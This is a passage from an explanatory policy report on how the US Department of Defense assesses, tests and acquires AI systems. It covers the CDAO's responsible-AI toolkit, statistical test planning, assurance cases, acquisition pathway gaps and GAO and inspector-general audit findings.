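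Leaving thresholds to projects makes sense because no single figure could suit finding boats, forecasting demand for spare parts and aiming weapons, and the people on each project know the most about its errors. But they also want the project to succeed, and they can set the threshold after seeing the results. The CDAO planned to add suggested benchmarks for common uses and a tool for recording who sets each gate and who decides whether a project has passed it.

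### Who reads the answers

The CDAO's guide says the toolkit has no "legal or policy authority" of its own. A team doesn't need an account to use it and, according to the CDAO, can save its answers as a file on its own computer and choose whom to send them to. Because the toolkit is a self-assessment, nobody outside the project has to check the answers, so a team could write "yes" beside every question without anyone noticing.

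The answers matter more if the team later faces a compulsory review, because the documents could help it through a legal review, a cybersecurity approval or the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual also refers testers to the toolkit. Johnson and Hanna planned a version for weapon reviews, with mock reviews to improve the paperwork. They also hoped to use Directive 3000.09 as a model for other policies that would require projects to show they align with the principles. Their plans would have kept the toolkit voluntary but given teams more reasons to complete it.

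The Defense Innovation Unit's older worksheets had stronger checks in one respect, because a program manager, a technical expert and a dedicated responsible AI team worked through the answers with each company. Some contracts required companies to comply, which they usually showed by getting the unit to accept a completed worksheet. The toolkit made similar questions available to the whole Pentagon but did not give every project those staff.

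### What happened when companies tried the worksheets

The best public evidence on use comes from these worksheets. The Defense Innovation Unit reported that eleven companies with active prototype contracts tried them in 2022. It estimated roughly 2 to 6 hours per worksheet, or 6 to 18 hours for all three phases, though the time varied widely with a project's risks. The unit found the demand on staff "considerable" and had no systematic way to decide which projects deserved the most attention.

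At first, several companies gave answers too short to show whether they complied. Some sent the worksheets to their lawyers because they could not tell whether the guidelines were law. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets about its algorithm. The unit promised confidentiality and asked for a description of the company's metrics instead of its source code, which resolved the concern.

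These episodes show that an informed reader can get better answers out of a company, but not that the answers made any system safer. The review contains no example of a company changing its model, or of the Pentagon dropping a project, because of a worksheet. The unit counted the process as successful if companies had raised and documented the problems they found, and did not require them to solve those problems.

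Results were worst for monitoring after deployment, which SHIELD's last step covers. The Pentagon often lacked the staff or tools to track a model's performance and relied on the company to monitor itself. Military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring, and the unit knew of no case of defense staff auditing an AI system already in use. A better questionnaire could remind teams to budget for monitoring, but the Pentagon would still have to find the money and auditors.

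### Does responsible practice speed things up?

The toolkit's designers argue that responsible AI work speeds up soldiers and engineers who need AI quickly, contrary to a common objection inside the Pentagon that it slows them down. They say troops are more likely to use a system if they have good reason to trust it, and can concentrate on their mission if they aren't worrying about how the software might fail. The CDAO argues that responsible AI therefore brings more capability to the battlefield. The designers also expect it to reassure allies, and they produced a version of the toolkit for NATO.

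Part of this argument seems plausible. Analysts who have seen the boat software miss obvious targets may ignore it, and a team with its test records in order should get through a review faster than one that has to reconstruct them. The toolkit also asks teams to measure whether users' confidence is justified, which guards against winning trust through marketing.

However, the evidence that the worksheets speed up a project is thin. In 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit saw a correlation between companies' grasp of responsible AI and their overall performance, but this covered only 11 companies, with no published figures for either quality. The unit also treated a company's responsible AI plan as a sign of general technical competence, which suggests that good engineers both build better systems and fill in better worksheets. That is a reason to ask for such a plan when choosing a supplier,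 as the unit recommended. Johnson and Hanna wanted the toolkit to help the Pentagon track how responsible AI affects mission success, which would be a much better test of its value.

### The version for generative AI

Testers can count the boat software's right and wrong answers. A chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports can fail in many more ways. It might invent a source, leave out the most important fact or reveal something its user should not see. The general toolkit barely mentions such systems, though it includes a question about whether human feedback used to tune a model has the same flaws as other data.

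Both 2024 briefings listed a generative AI version of the toolkit as future work, and the CDAO released one that December. It keeps the general assessment and adds one specifically for generative AI. Generative AI projects could follow this voluntary toolkit, but the compulsory procedures in the Pentagon's testing manual did not cover them.

### From "responsible" to "reliable" and back

By May 2025 the CDAO had renamed its website the "Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit", keeping the initials. "Reliable" is only one of the five principles, though the CDAO still promised on the site to improve alignment with all of them.

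The CDAO also revised the questions. In an earlier version of the page on risks, it told teams to consider harm to society, the environment, and political and economic structures. By September 2025, it had removed that instruction, a suggestion to create a procedure for ethical tradeoffs, and a reference to "moral injuries" among users and commanders. In the revised questions, it also replaced references to DAGR with references to a risk manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

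The revision also added work for teams, who had to identify who was responsible for each project's risks, describe the limits on their use of data, and record their discussions with the official who authorizes software to operate. The revised page still included a question about how program reviews would assess alignment with the AI principles. The revision narrowed the range of harms that teams should consider but tied the assessment more closely to decisions that someone outside the team has to make.

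By February 2026, after the Pentagon issued its new AI strategy in January, the word "Responsible" was back. A CDAO page from February describes the toolkit as a "self-evaluation resource" for Department of War projects. More than two years after the toolkit's launch, the page still calls it a minimum viable product, meaning a basic first version.

Other Pentagon pages continued to recommend the toolkit. The CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asked organizations in February 2026 whether they were using it effectively, and a Department of Defense cybersecurity guide advises readers to use the guide and the toolkit together. The CDAO had planned to develop DAGR into a full risk framework for the Pentagon with NIST's help in 2024, but in August 2026 the CDAO's list of risk resources included neither DAGR nor a successor to it. The list did include NIST's own framework and the Pentagon's cybersecurity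 rules.

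## How is military AI tested before it is fielded?

A team that uses the toolkit can set its own thresholds, but it then has to test whether its software meets them. Testers of ordinary equipment try it under a limited number of conditions and estimate how it will perform under the conditions in between. That approach works badly for machine-learning models, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains the problem and recommends optional ways around it. The department's binding rules are in its operational testing manual of December 2024.

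### Why ordinary test methods fall short

Testers who fire a howitzer at targets 5, 10 and 15 kilometers away can estimate its accuracy at 12 kilometers because a gun's performance changes gradually with range. Engineers also know where to expect abrupt changes. Aircraft and shells behave differently near the speed of sound, and a two-way voice link becomes much harder to use when the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. According to the guidebook, usually no theory predicts where a machine learning model's performance will change abruptly.

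The boat-finding software from the toolkit example might detect a white hull from 2,000 feet and from 4,000 feet but miss it from 3,000 because of how sunlight falls on the waves. Such failures can occur anywhere in the operating envelope, the stated conditions in which a system should work and for which its test results hold. Standard statistical designs assume that performance changes smoothly between test points, so they tend to make the software look more predictable than it is. The Department of Defense therefore recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance. The software's sensitivity to small changes also makes failures hard to reproduce, since no second flight will produce an identical photograph.

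Test data can also have the same gaps as the training data. If developers and testers both used photographs of boats taken only in calm summer weather, the software could score well and then fail in winter. Testers can't solve this simply by choosing very different photographs, because they may learn little when a model fails on data too unlike its training data. Researchers are still developing ways to measure how similar the training and test data are. Early in a project, testers mostly have to rely on experts' opinions about whether the data match the places where troops will use the system.

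Testers also can't work out how a model reaches its answers by inspecting its parameters, the values that training adjusts. An image model can have hundreds of millions of them, and most have no plain meaning. The boat software might have learned to look for wakes instead of hulls. It would then find most moving boats but miss a drifting one whose crew needed help, and a tester who saw only the overall score might not notice.

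Test results go out of date quickly when a model is updated often, because each update can introduce new errors. Testers also cannot forecast a model's reliability with the failure curves they use for engine parts. The CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) described testing every operating condition as impossible and called for monitoring after fielding.

The guidebook does not cover "procedural" AI, such as expert systems with human-written rules, because ordinary software tests work for it.

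### The guidebook's remedies

The cheapest way to avoid pursuing an infeasible system is to involve testers before anyone has chosen a design. They can check whether enough suitable data exists, whether people can do the job the plan leaves to them, and, for an airborne system, whether the aircraft can power and cool the necessary computer. Finding a problem at that stage may save years of work.

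Testers should also check what developers are trying to maximize. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical agent detector whose builder earns more if the device catches a higher share of attacks. Training will then make the model more likely to sound the alarm. If the detector samples the air once a minute and wrongly reports an agent in 1 percent of clean samples, it will raise about 14 false alarms a day. Troops will probably stop reacting to them, which would make the detector useless even though the model met its specification. Testers who know the mission can spot this conflict while the contract and the training targets can still be changed.

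Data need their own tests. Testers verify that the data are correct, properly labeled, sufficient and free from tampering, then validate that they cover the intended mission and represent it fairly. A set of correctly labeled summer photographs would pass verification but fail validation if the mission included winter. The Department of Defense recommends that developers supply a data card, like the one in the toolkit example, and a model card describing the model's functions and known weaknesses. Both cards help testers decide where to look for problems.

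Testers can search for the worst cases through adversarial testing, in which a program changes an input, checks the model's answer and uses it to choose the next change. The program might vary the glare on a photograph until the boat-detection software stops detecting a boat, then explore similar photographs. This finds failures that a fixed grid of test points would miss. However, the tools need a simulated environment that an authority has approved for the purpose, and testers cannot tell from a list of failures how often troops will encounter them.

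Formal methods use mathematical proof instead of sampling. An analyst might prove that no change in brightness below a certain limit can alter the model's label for a particular photograph. The proof holds even for changes nobody tested, but only within that limit. Most things that matter at sea, such as fog or an unfamiliar hull, are harder to define than brightness.

Explanation tools, which show what influenced a model's output, could reveal that the boat software relies on wakes. The guidebook cautions that most research on these tools has aimed at explaining outputs to users and has had limited value for planning tests or diagnosing failures.

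If a model is still unreliable in some conditions, engineers can limit the damage with **runtime assurance**. They pair the model with a less capable but more dependable alternative, and a decision module chooses between them as the system runs. The module might switch to the alternative when an input looks unlike the training data or when a tiny change to the input would alter the model's answer. For the boat software, the alternative could be an analyst who examines every photograph with heavy glare.

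Testers therefore also have to establish that the module detects unreliable outputs in time, that the system can switch to the alternative and back, and that the alternative can do the job in the conditions where the main model failed. If the alternative is a person, testers also have to consider fatigue and response time. For example, an analyst who has had nothing to do for three hours may not be ready to review 200 photographs at once.

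### How many successful trials are enough?

To learn how often a system fails, testers still have to count. The simplest case is a test with no failures, for which there is a standard formula. If a system's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it succeeds in *n* trials in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. For a system that works 90 percent of the time, the chance of 28 straight successes is 5.2 percent, and the chance of 29 is 4.7 percent. A clean run of 29 trials is therefore the shortest that a system no better than 90 percent would achieve less than 5 percent of the time. Testers call this 95 percent confidence. In general:

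n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(required success rate)

Testers round the result up to a whole number. The last column below comes from a similar calculation for a test that allows one failure.

| Required success rate | Trials needed at 95% confidence, no failures | Trials needed at 95% confidence, at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each extra nine of required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of test flights by about ten. A program may be able to afford 29 flights, but rarely 2,995. Testers also have to choose the plan in advance, because extending a test after every failure until the system passes would lower the real confidence below the stated level.

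The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them at random from the operating envelope, in proportion to expected use. Three hundred frames from one video of one boat are closer to a single trial than to 300 independent ones. If the envelope includes fog but the testers fly only on clear days, the result holds only for clear days.

Even a random sample can miss a small group of conditions in which the model always fails. If these make up 1 percent of the conditions the system is meant to handle, 299 random trials will miss them all about 5 percent of the time. That risk may be acceptable if the weather determines which conditions occur, but it is much less acceptable if an enemy can find the conditions that cause failure and recreate them every day. Testers therefore need to search for worst cases as well as count successes.

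Retraining weakens the result further, because the trials tested an earlier version of the model. Suppose a program runs 100 trials on each of three successive versions and sees no failures. Only the last 100 trials tested the current version, and they support a success rate of about 97 percent, whereas 300 trials on that version would have supported 99 percent. A program that retrains monthly and has to show 99 percent each time needs 299 trials a month, or 3,588 a year. Engineers can use older results if they have good grounds to think that the versions behave alike, but this is hard to show for a model that is sensitive to small changes.

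Testers can easily repeat a test on each version of a model by reusing stored photographs. But if developers learn which photographs caused failures and adjust the model to fit them, passing the same test later proves little. Withholding test data from developers protects against this until they gain access to it. Simulation can also supply thousands of trials, though the CDAO advised in the guidebook that simulations were not yet ready to replace realistic missions.

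The testing manual mentions "statistical significance" but sets no confidence level or minimum number of trials, so a program could follow it with either 29 trials or 2,995.

### Testing at four levels

The CDAO (2024) published four frameworks, one each for testing the model, the wider system, the people who use it, and the mission. These frameworks are also advisory. The last column of the table below lists the principles for which each level of testing gives the most useful evidence.

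| Level | What testers examine | What good results leave open | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model alone, usually on stored data | How it performs on military hardware | Reliable, equitable, traceable |
| Systems integration | The model with its sensors, computers and other software | Whether people use its output well | Reliable, governable |
| Human-systems integration | People and the system working together | Whether the unit can complete a realistic mission | Responsible, traceable, governable |
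| Operational | Typical users in realistic missions | Conditions nobody tried, and later changes | Reliable, responsible, governable |

The model level is the best place to look for bias because testers can run thousands of cases and compare results for different kinds of boat. They can also test without knowing the right answers by changing an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, which is called metamorphic testing. If the software counts four boats in a photograph and three after testers rotate it, at least one count is wrong.

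**Systems integration** testing can uncover faults that no single component has. The computer on the patrol aircraft might compress photographs to save space and blur the smallest wooden boats, even though the camera and the model each work properly alone. The CDAO therefore advises adding and testing components step by step. Its framework covers functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and data exchange with other systems. At this level, engineers can also confirm that a shutdown command stops the software.

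The **human-systems** framework has 13 topics, including workload, usability and awareness of the system's limits. The CDAO arranges them around a military model of decision-making in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. To test trust, for example, testers compare how much people rely on the system with how well it performs. The boat software makes five times as many mistakes in glare as in clear weather, so if analysts accept its output as readily in both conditions, their trust doesn't match its performance, and more trust would make things worse.

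The CDAO recommends evaluating training with ordinary troops instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, who may get good results from a system that would be too hard for everyone else to use. It found no ready-made measurements for two of the 13 topics, explanations and emergent behavior (unplanned behavior that arises when parts of a system interact).

Operational tests come closest to measuring what commanders care about. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional division in the US Air Force, where developmental tests focus on safe flight and contract compliance, and operational tests focus on tactics and how units will use the aircraft. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wants testing in realistic missions to start during development, because a problem with the training data that is found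 late may force the whole project to start over. It also suggests fielding a system to a few users first and intervening if performance drops below set thresholds.

A good model score may not lead to better mission results. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, makes this point about technical measures in general. Suppose an update to the boat software raises recall from 91 to 95 percent but triples the false marks. The analysts might take so long to dismiss them that aircraft reach fewer boats in time. Only a test that includes the analysts and the aircraft would reveal that the update had made the squadron less effective.

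Generative AI is harder to test at all four levels because users give it tasks that its developers didn't plan for. The Department of Defense notes that testers may have to establish how well a model does its specified task and which other tasks it can and can't do reliably. The department describes such testing as still in its infancy.

### What programs must do

Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what staff must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon technical information center. The Department of Defense (2025) followed the February guidebook with a companion on autonomous systems, completed that September. The two guidebooks cover different subjects, since autonomy means people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way for the machine to do it.

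The binding texts are the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.98 and, for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, Manual 5000.101. Beyond the rules on withheld data and contracts, the Department of Defense's manual contains these obligations:

- Test plans must "clarify when, how, and how often models are trained" and identify the testing that retraining requires.
- Operational testers must define what would make a test adequate, for example how closely the test data match the real environment.
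- Testers must "document unexpected outcomes that occur in the operational environment."
- Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its training data, disguising inputs to fool it and extracting information from it.
- Testers must "enable timely detection of data drift", meaning changes in the inputs that could make the model less accurate, and must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.
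- Program managers must plan how to keep the AI up to date as missions change.

The manual requires programs to test a model both alone and combined with the rest of its system. The combined tests must evaluate the consequences of errors. For tests of the model alone, the manual only lists what they "may include", such as tracking bias and instability. Programs therefore have the most freedom when testing the model alone, which is where bias is easiest to measure.

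Operational testers also have to consider all five AI principles when they judge whether a system is effective and suitable. This makes the principles part of an official evaluation, which the toolkit alone could not do. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment enforces the manual for programs where that official makes the milestone decisions. For other programs, the heads of the services and agencies have to comply with it through their own acquisition executives, program managers and testers.

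### Principles without agreed measures

Testers can assess "reliable" most directly, since they can count errors. They can also test much of "governable", for example by measuring how long an operator takes to notice a fault and switch the system off. "Traceable" and "equitable" are harder to test.

The guidebook's main tools for traceability are data cards, model cards and explanation methods. A reviewer can easily check whether a card exists, but it is harder to check whether the relevant staff have the "appropriate understanding" of the technology that the principle requires. Testers could quiz operators or ask them to predict the system's behavior, and the manual calls for evaluating how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions. But there is no agreed passing score for appropriate understanding, and quizzing operators would not show whether an auditor could reconstruct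 how the developers built the model.

Equity can be measured in several ways, and there is no agreement on which to use. The boat software found 98 percent of fiberglass boats but 70 percent of wooden ones. Testers who instead compared false alarms, or the number of crews who receive help, might reach a different conclusion. The manual defines "equitable" as fair and unbiased but doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. The guidebook summarizes Pentagon policy as seven goals for responsible AI. "Equitable" is not among them, although the guidebook does recommend checking data for unwanted bias. It also notes that bias is especially hard to find when the data don't identify the affected group. Without labels for the wooden boats, for example, the team could not have calculated the gap in detection rates.

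### From test results to an assurance case

By the end of testing, a program may have a series of trials without failures, a list of adversarial failures, a proof about brightness and interviews with analysts. Someone then has to judge what these results show together. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They work at the CDAO, the nonprofit research organization MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Programs don't have to use the framework.

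They define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. That statement is the top-level claim. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the claim is true. The boat team could divide its claim into smaller ones:

- The software finds at least 90 percent of each type of boat in daylight, as tests on withheld photographs show.
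- Analysts notice when glare makes it unreliable, as trials with ordinary squadron staff show.
- The squadron can return to the previous version within ten minutes, as a timed exercise shows.

The model's recall for wooden boats is 70 percent, so the first claim is false. The team can improve the model, narrow the scope to fiberglass boats, or try to persuade the people responsible that the risk is acceptable.

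The process has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. During preparation, the boat team might define the software's scope, identify risks and write the assurance plan, which describes how the team will build its argument. To establish assurance, the team would gather the evidence and ask the relevant people to accept the argument. Maintaining assurance means continued monitoring, with new checks at regular intervals or after events such as retraining. This last phase matters because an argument based on the 299 trials described earlier needs revising when a new model replaces the one tested.

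Kapusta and colleagues also want to combine reviews that specialists now conduct separately. In one of their examples, security testers check a robot for familiar software flaws while a safety board examines its mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, but neither considers whether a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. If the two groups had to support a shared claim, they would be more likely to notice the gap.

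The framework includes explicit approval gates, which the toolkit lacks, and its designers expect clearer requirements to speed up fielding. However, it lets the developer choose how to assess risk and sets no fixed value for "sufficient confidence". A team that writes its own case also has an incentive to choose favorable claims. Much would therefore depend on whether the people who accept the case are independent enough to ask what it omits.

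### What the public can see of the results

Few published tests of fielded military AI include both the test design and error rates. The law requires the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which the Pentagon has cut back, to report on its work every year, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But these reports summarize many programs and can't replace the data from individual tests.

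The military's use of the Maven Smart System is evidence of the system's speed and of demand for it, but not of how often it identifies the right target. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, use Maven to analyze intelligence and operational data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Maven also helped the military strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the war with Iran.

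Researchers have published more about prototypes. In *AI algorithm for personalized resource allocation and treatment of hemorrhage casualties*, Jin, Frock and colleagues (2024) tested an AI model for deciding which bleeding patients should receive scarce fluids. They used a computer model of the heart and lungs to generate artificial casualties. The AI used the first 10 minutes of a casualty's vital signs to predict the results of different fluid allocations 60 minutes later. The researchers then used these predictions to choose the best allocation in simulated mass-casualty events.

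Using a simulated patient suits an early test because nobody could ethically withhold fluids from wounded soldiers to see what happens. However, it tests only the AI model. If the simulated heart and lungs differ from real ones in an important way, the same error could affect both training and testing, and the score would not reveal it. Before a medic relied on the software, testers would still need to try it with real monitors and tired medics, in field conditions where a sensor may slip off a patient's finger.

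## Do the requirements reach US acquisition programs?

The Pentagon's rules and guidebooks on AI affect a program only if the program's office uses them when writing plans and contracts. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced how the documents would guide a hypothetical program, and government auditors have examined real programs. The researchers and the auditors both found that offices often lack specific instructions. There is no known public example of the Pentagon delaying, changing or stopping a program for failing a requirement based on the AI principles.

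### The Software Acquisition Pathway

In 2020 the Pentagon reorganized its acquisition rules into six pathways for different kinds of purchases. The main route for military software is now the Software Acquisition Pathway, which follows DoD Instruction 5000.87. The pathway has a planning phase and an execution phase.

During planning, the program office works out what users need and how valuable the software would be to them. It also has to write:

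- an acquisition strategy, which explains how the office will buy and manage the software and includes its plans for data and cybersecurity;
- a test strategy, which explains how testers will check each feature and the software as a whole;
- an intellectual property strategy, which identifies the rights the government needs to use and maintain the software and its data;
- a program protection plan for keeping sensitive information and technology safe;
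- a product support strategy, which covers upkeep and updates after delivery.

The execution phase begins once the office has finished this work and a senior official has approved it. Developers release a basic version early and improve it in short cycles of building, testing and user feedback. The program can also seek a continuous authorization to operate, which lets it release updates without a new security approval each time.

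This approach suits software that engineers improve every few weeks. But it could also let a retrained model reach troops as easily as a fix to a software menu, unless the program's plans require extra checks.

### An imaginary targeting program

Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, examined whether an office following this pathway would find enough guidance to buy AI. They used a hypothetical program that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, with an operator making the final decision. The software has to run on equipment near the fighting, where unreliable connections make it harder to update and check.

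The comparison case is a hypothetical conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights from weather, airspace and aircraft data. Both programs follow the same pathway, so a gap that affects only the targeting program probably comes from its use of AI.

The researchers listed 20 documents that a program office might need as of November 2025. The list includes binding instructions on engineering and testing, the services' own acquisition rules, the responsible AI toolkit, and a White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum on buying AI. It also includes DoD Instruction 5000.90, a cybersecurity instruction that some commercial websites describe as an AI rule. This instruction applies equally to the flight planner and the targeting software.

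Lugo and Davis then took both programs through five planning tasks and rated the guidance for each task. They called it "explicit" if it contained a direct order, an assigned role, a trigger for a decision or specific content that the office had to write. "Partial" guidance was relevant but too vague for offices to apply consistently. "Absent" meant an office would have to work out the answer alone.

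| Planning task | Rating for the targeting program | What the guidance covers | What is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Protecting data and negotiating rights early | Origin of training data, quality of labels, dataset versions, data for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | AI performance measures and the operating envelope, once the office adds the CDAO's guidance | AI-specific content in the core testing instructions |
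| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security tests and supply-chain checks | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Upkeep | Partial | Monitoring, updates and return to earlier versions | Ways to detect drift, and triggers for retraining and new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Accountability, limits on use and human control, in general terms | A required document or gate for checking them |

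No task was rated "absent", so the Pentagon has published something relevant to all five. The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner on every task, because ordinary software practices covered what it required.

The gap in data guidance could add costs after delivery. Suppose the targeting office pays a company to train a model on 50,000 labeled images of vehicles. The instructions direct the office to protect the images and plan for the right to reuse them, but don't clearly require it to set a limit on wrong labels or record which dataset version produced which model. The office could end up with a working model and legal rights to the images, but without the records it needs to retrain the model.

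Poor traceability would matter most after an accident. If the software recommended a school bus as a target, investigators would need to know whether the cause was a coding error, corrupted training data or a compromised component from another company. Without a record of what went into that release, they might not find out, and engineers might not know which earlier version was safe to restore. The Pentagon promises auditable methods and data under its "traceable" principle, but the pathway doesn't clearly require such a record.

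The guidance on upkeep is stronger on monitoring than on how to act on the results. The OMB memorandum supports contract terms for continued testing and recommends test data that the supplier cannot see. But no document on the list sets a standard way to detect drift or specifies how far performance can fall before engineers must retrain the model. The boat-finding team in the toolkit example set its own limit on missed boats, but another team could set no limit and still follow the pathway. Lugo and Davis worry that offices will then treat major changes to a model as routine software updates.

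The general policies on human oversight are extensive, but Instruction 5000.87 has no fixed check, before a program enters its execution phase, that operators can supervise and override the software.

### How much the ratings show

"Explicit" describes how clear the guidance is, and an office may still be free to ignore it. The AI-specific testing guidance comes from the CDAO's advisory frameworks. An office that doesn't know about them could write a test strategy suited to software that always gives the same output for the same input, and miss the failures that make AI hard to test.

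The list of 20 documents omits the Pentagon's binding testing manual of December 2024, which covers withheld test data, retraining and drift. It also omits Directive 3000.09, whose rules on human judgment could apply if the targeting software formed part of a weapon. Including both would probably strengthen the guidance on testing, upkeep and human oversight, and it would support the researchers' main complaint that the relevant rules are scattered. A busy program office that relies on the list could easily overlook both documents.

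The study has other limits, most of which Lugo and Davis acknowledge. They examined documents for the planning phase, so they could not see what offices do, such as whether experienced ones fill the gaps themselves or careless ones ignore clear instructions. One analyst assigned all the ratings, because only one of the two researchers had worked in defense acquisition, and nobody measured whether a second analyst would agree. The results may apply less well to autonomous systems or to chatbots that the Pentagon buys for general use.

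### A separate track for AI

The pathway already has one track for applications and another for software embedded in military equipment. Lugo and Davis propose adding a track for AI, with these requirements:

- The data strategy would have an annex on the origin, labeling, versions and delivery of training and test data.
- The product support strategy would define what triggers monitoring, retraining, a return to an earlier version and new approval.
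- Each release would come with a record connecting the model to its data.
- Reviewers would check the plans for human oversight at set points.

They also want the Pentagon to review lessons from AI programs at those points and use them in later acquisition decisions.

The main difficulty would be deciding which programs belong on the track, since many combine a small AI component with a lot of ordinary software. A full set of AI documents would be excessive for a maintenance database with one predictive feature. But an office that has never bought AI may accept whatever terms the supplier offers, and the track would help it ask for training data and retraining rights before it signs a contract.

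### Differences between the services

The services have filled some gaps themselves, but in different ways. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) describes the Air Force's guidebook, written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the most structured process available to program managers. It covers the steps from defining a problem to specifying what a company must deliver, but it is informal, and program offices adopt it unevenly.

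The Army usually acquires AI as part of a program for a particular vehicle or aircraft. That program's office therefore shapes the contract and test plan, and several offices may build similar AI tools that don't work together. The Navy does have shared software infrastructure, but designed it for ships.

The services also lack a common standard for the evidence in an assurance case. Each service's testers decide which statistical methods are valid, how many trials are enough and which attacks to simulate. Courtney gives the example of a model that predicts maintenance needs for Air Force engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would not have to accept or even read the Air Force's evidence. Some new testing would be sensible, because a turbine at sea works under different conditions. But two services could reach opposite decisions about the same evidence just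 because they set different thresholds.

The 2026 defense authorization act may reduce these differences. According to Courtney, it required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, test procedures and principles for ethical use.

Program offices are also under pressure to move faster. Permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer, while the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. Staff at the Pentagon's operational test office told GAO that the services could also avoid certain operational and live-fire tests by using the "middle tier" pathway, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding.

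### What auditors found

Auditors need to know which AI programs exist before they can check whether those programs follow the rules. The Pentagon's first inventory, from April 2021, left out classified projects and those funded from operations and maintenance budgets. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) reports that the Navy had 215 projects, about 39 of them with procurement funding. Many were therefore still research projects, which acquisition rules affect less.

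GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022) recommended a plan for completing the Pentagon's AI inventory, and the Pentagon later produced such a plan. By February 2026, the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Unlike most federal agencies, it doesn't have to publish its inventory.

Progress on acquisition guidance has been slower. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) found that neither the Pentagon nor the services had issued guidance specifically on acquiring AI. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write department-wide guidance, drawing on the practices of private companies, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. All agreed, but the services were waiting for the Pentagon's guidance. The 2022 responsible AI strategy had also called for an "Acquisition Toolkit" containing standard contract clauses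 and evaluation criteria. The toolkit was still under development in September 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

The Pentagon also had trouble identifying the people who would do this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) reported that the Pentagon had not fully defined its AI workforce, and MeriTalk noted that it could not determine which positions required AI skills. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by March 2027. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that three of the ten authorized positions in the Pentagon's responsible AI office were filled in February 2026.

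The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, set out to examine how the CDAO made AI policy and bought AI. DoD OIG's evaluation of the CDAO (2024) explains that the work was narrowed to strategy and policy because important documents were overdue. A directive defining the CDAO's responsibilities, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. The inspector general said it would consider evaluating acquisition in the future.

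A joint evaluation of Maven followed in February 2026. According to MeriTalk, it was meant to assess how well the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven into its work and delivered it to military users. The public listing for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* includes one open recommendation, but its text is classified.

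| Audit | Recommendations to the Pentagon and services | Reply | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, March 2022 | Seven, on strategy, inventory and cooperation | Agreed with all | Six closed; one on roles and responsibilities open (April 2026) |
| GAO, June 2023 | Four, on acquisition guidance | Agreed with all | Three open, one partly addressed (August 2026) |
| GAO, December 2023 | Three, on the AI workforce | Partly agreed | Two open, one partly addressed (August 2026) |
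| DoD OIG, November 2024 | Two, on carrying out the AI strategy and completing AI policy | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Strategy closed; policy open (June 2026) |
| DoW OIG, February 2026 | One, classified | Not public | Open |
| GAO, April 2026 | One, on collecting lessons from AI purchases | Agreed | No completion date given |

In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations. It also recommended that the CDAO address staffing for responsible AI and define roles and meeting frequency for the forum where officials discuss responsible AI problems.

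The same audit included the most direct public evidence on whether the principles reach individual projects. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use case each. In four cases, respondents said no requirements matched the tenets of the responsible AI strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs.

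Ten selected cases can't show how common these problems are across all 378. Some respondents may also have overlooked requirements that existed under other names. But if the people answering for a project don't know of any relevant requirement, they are unlikely to be enforcing one.

### Has any program failed a requirement?

Maven is the closest public case. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. They then found they couldn't hold companies accountable for the weekly deliveries the project needed. Before awarding follow-on contracts, they began adding measures and performance requirements for the models.

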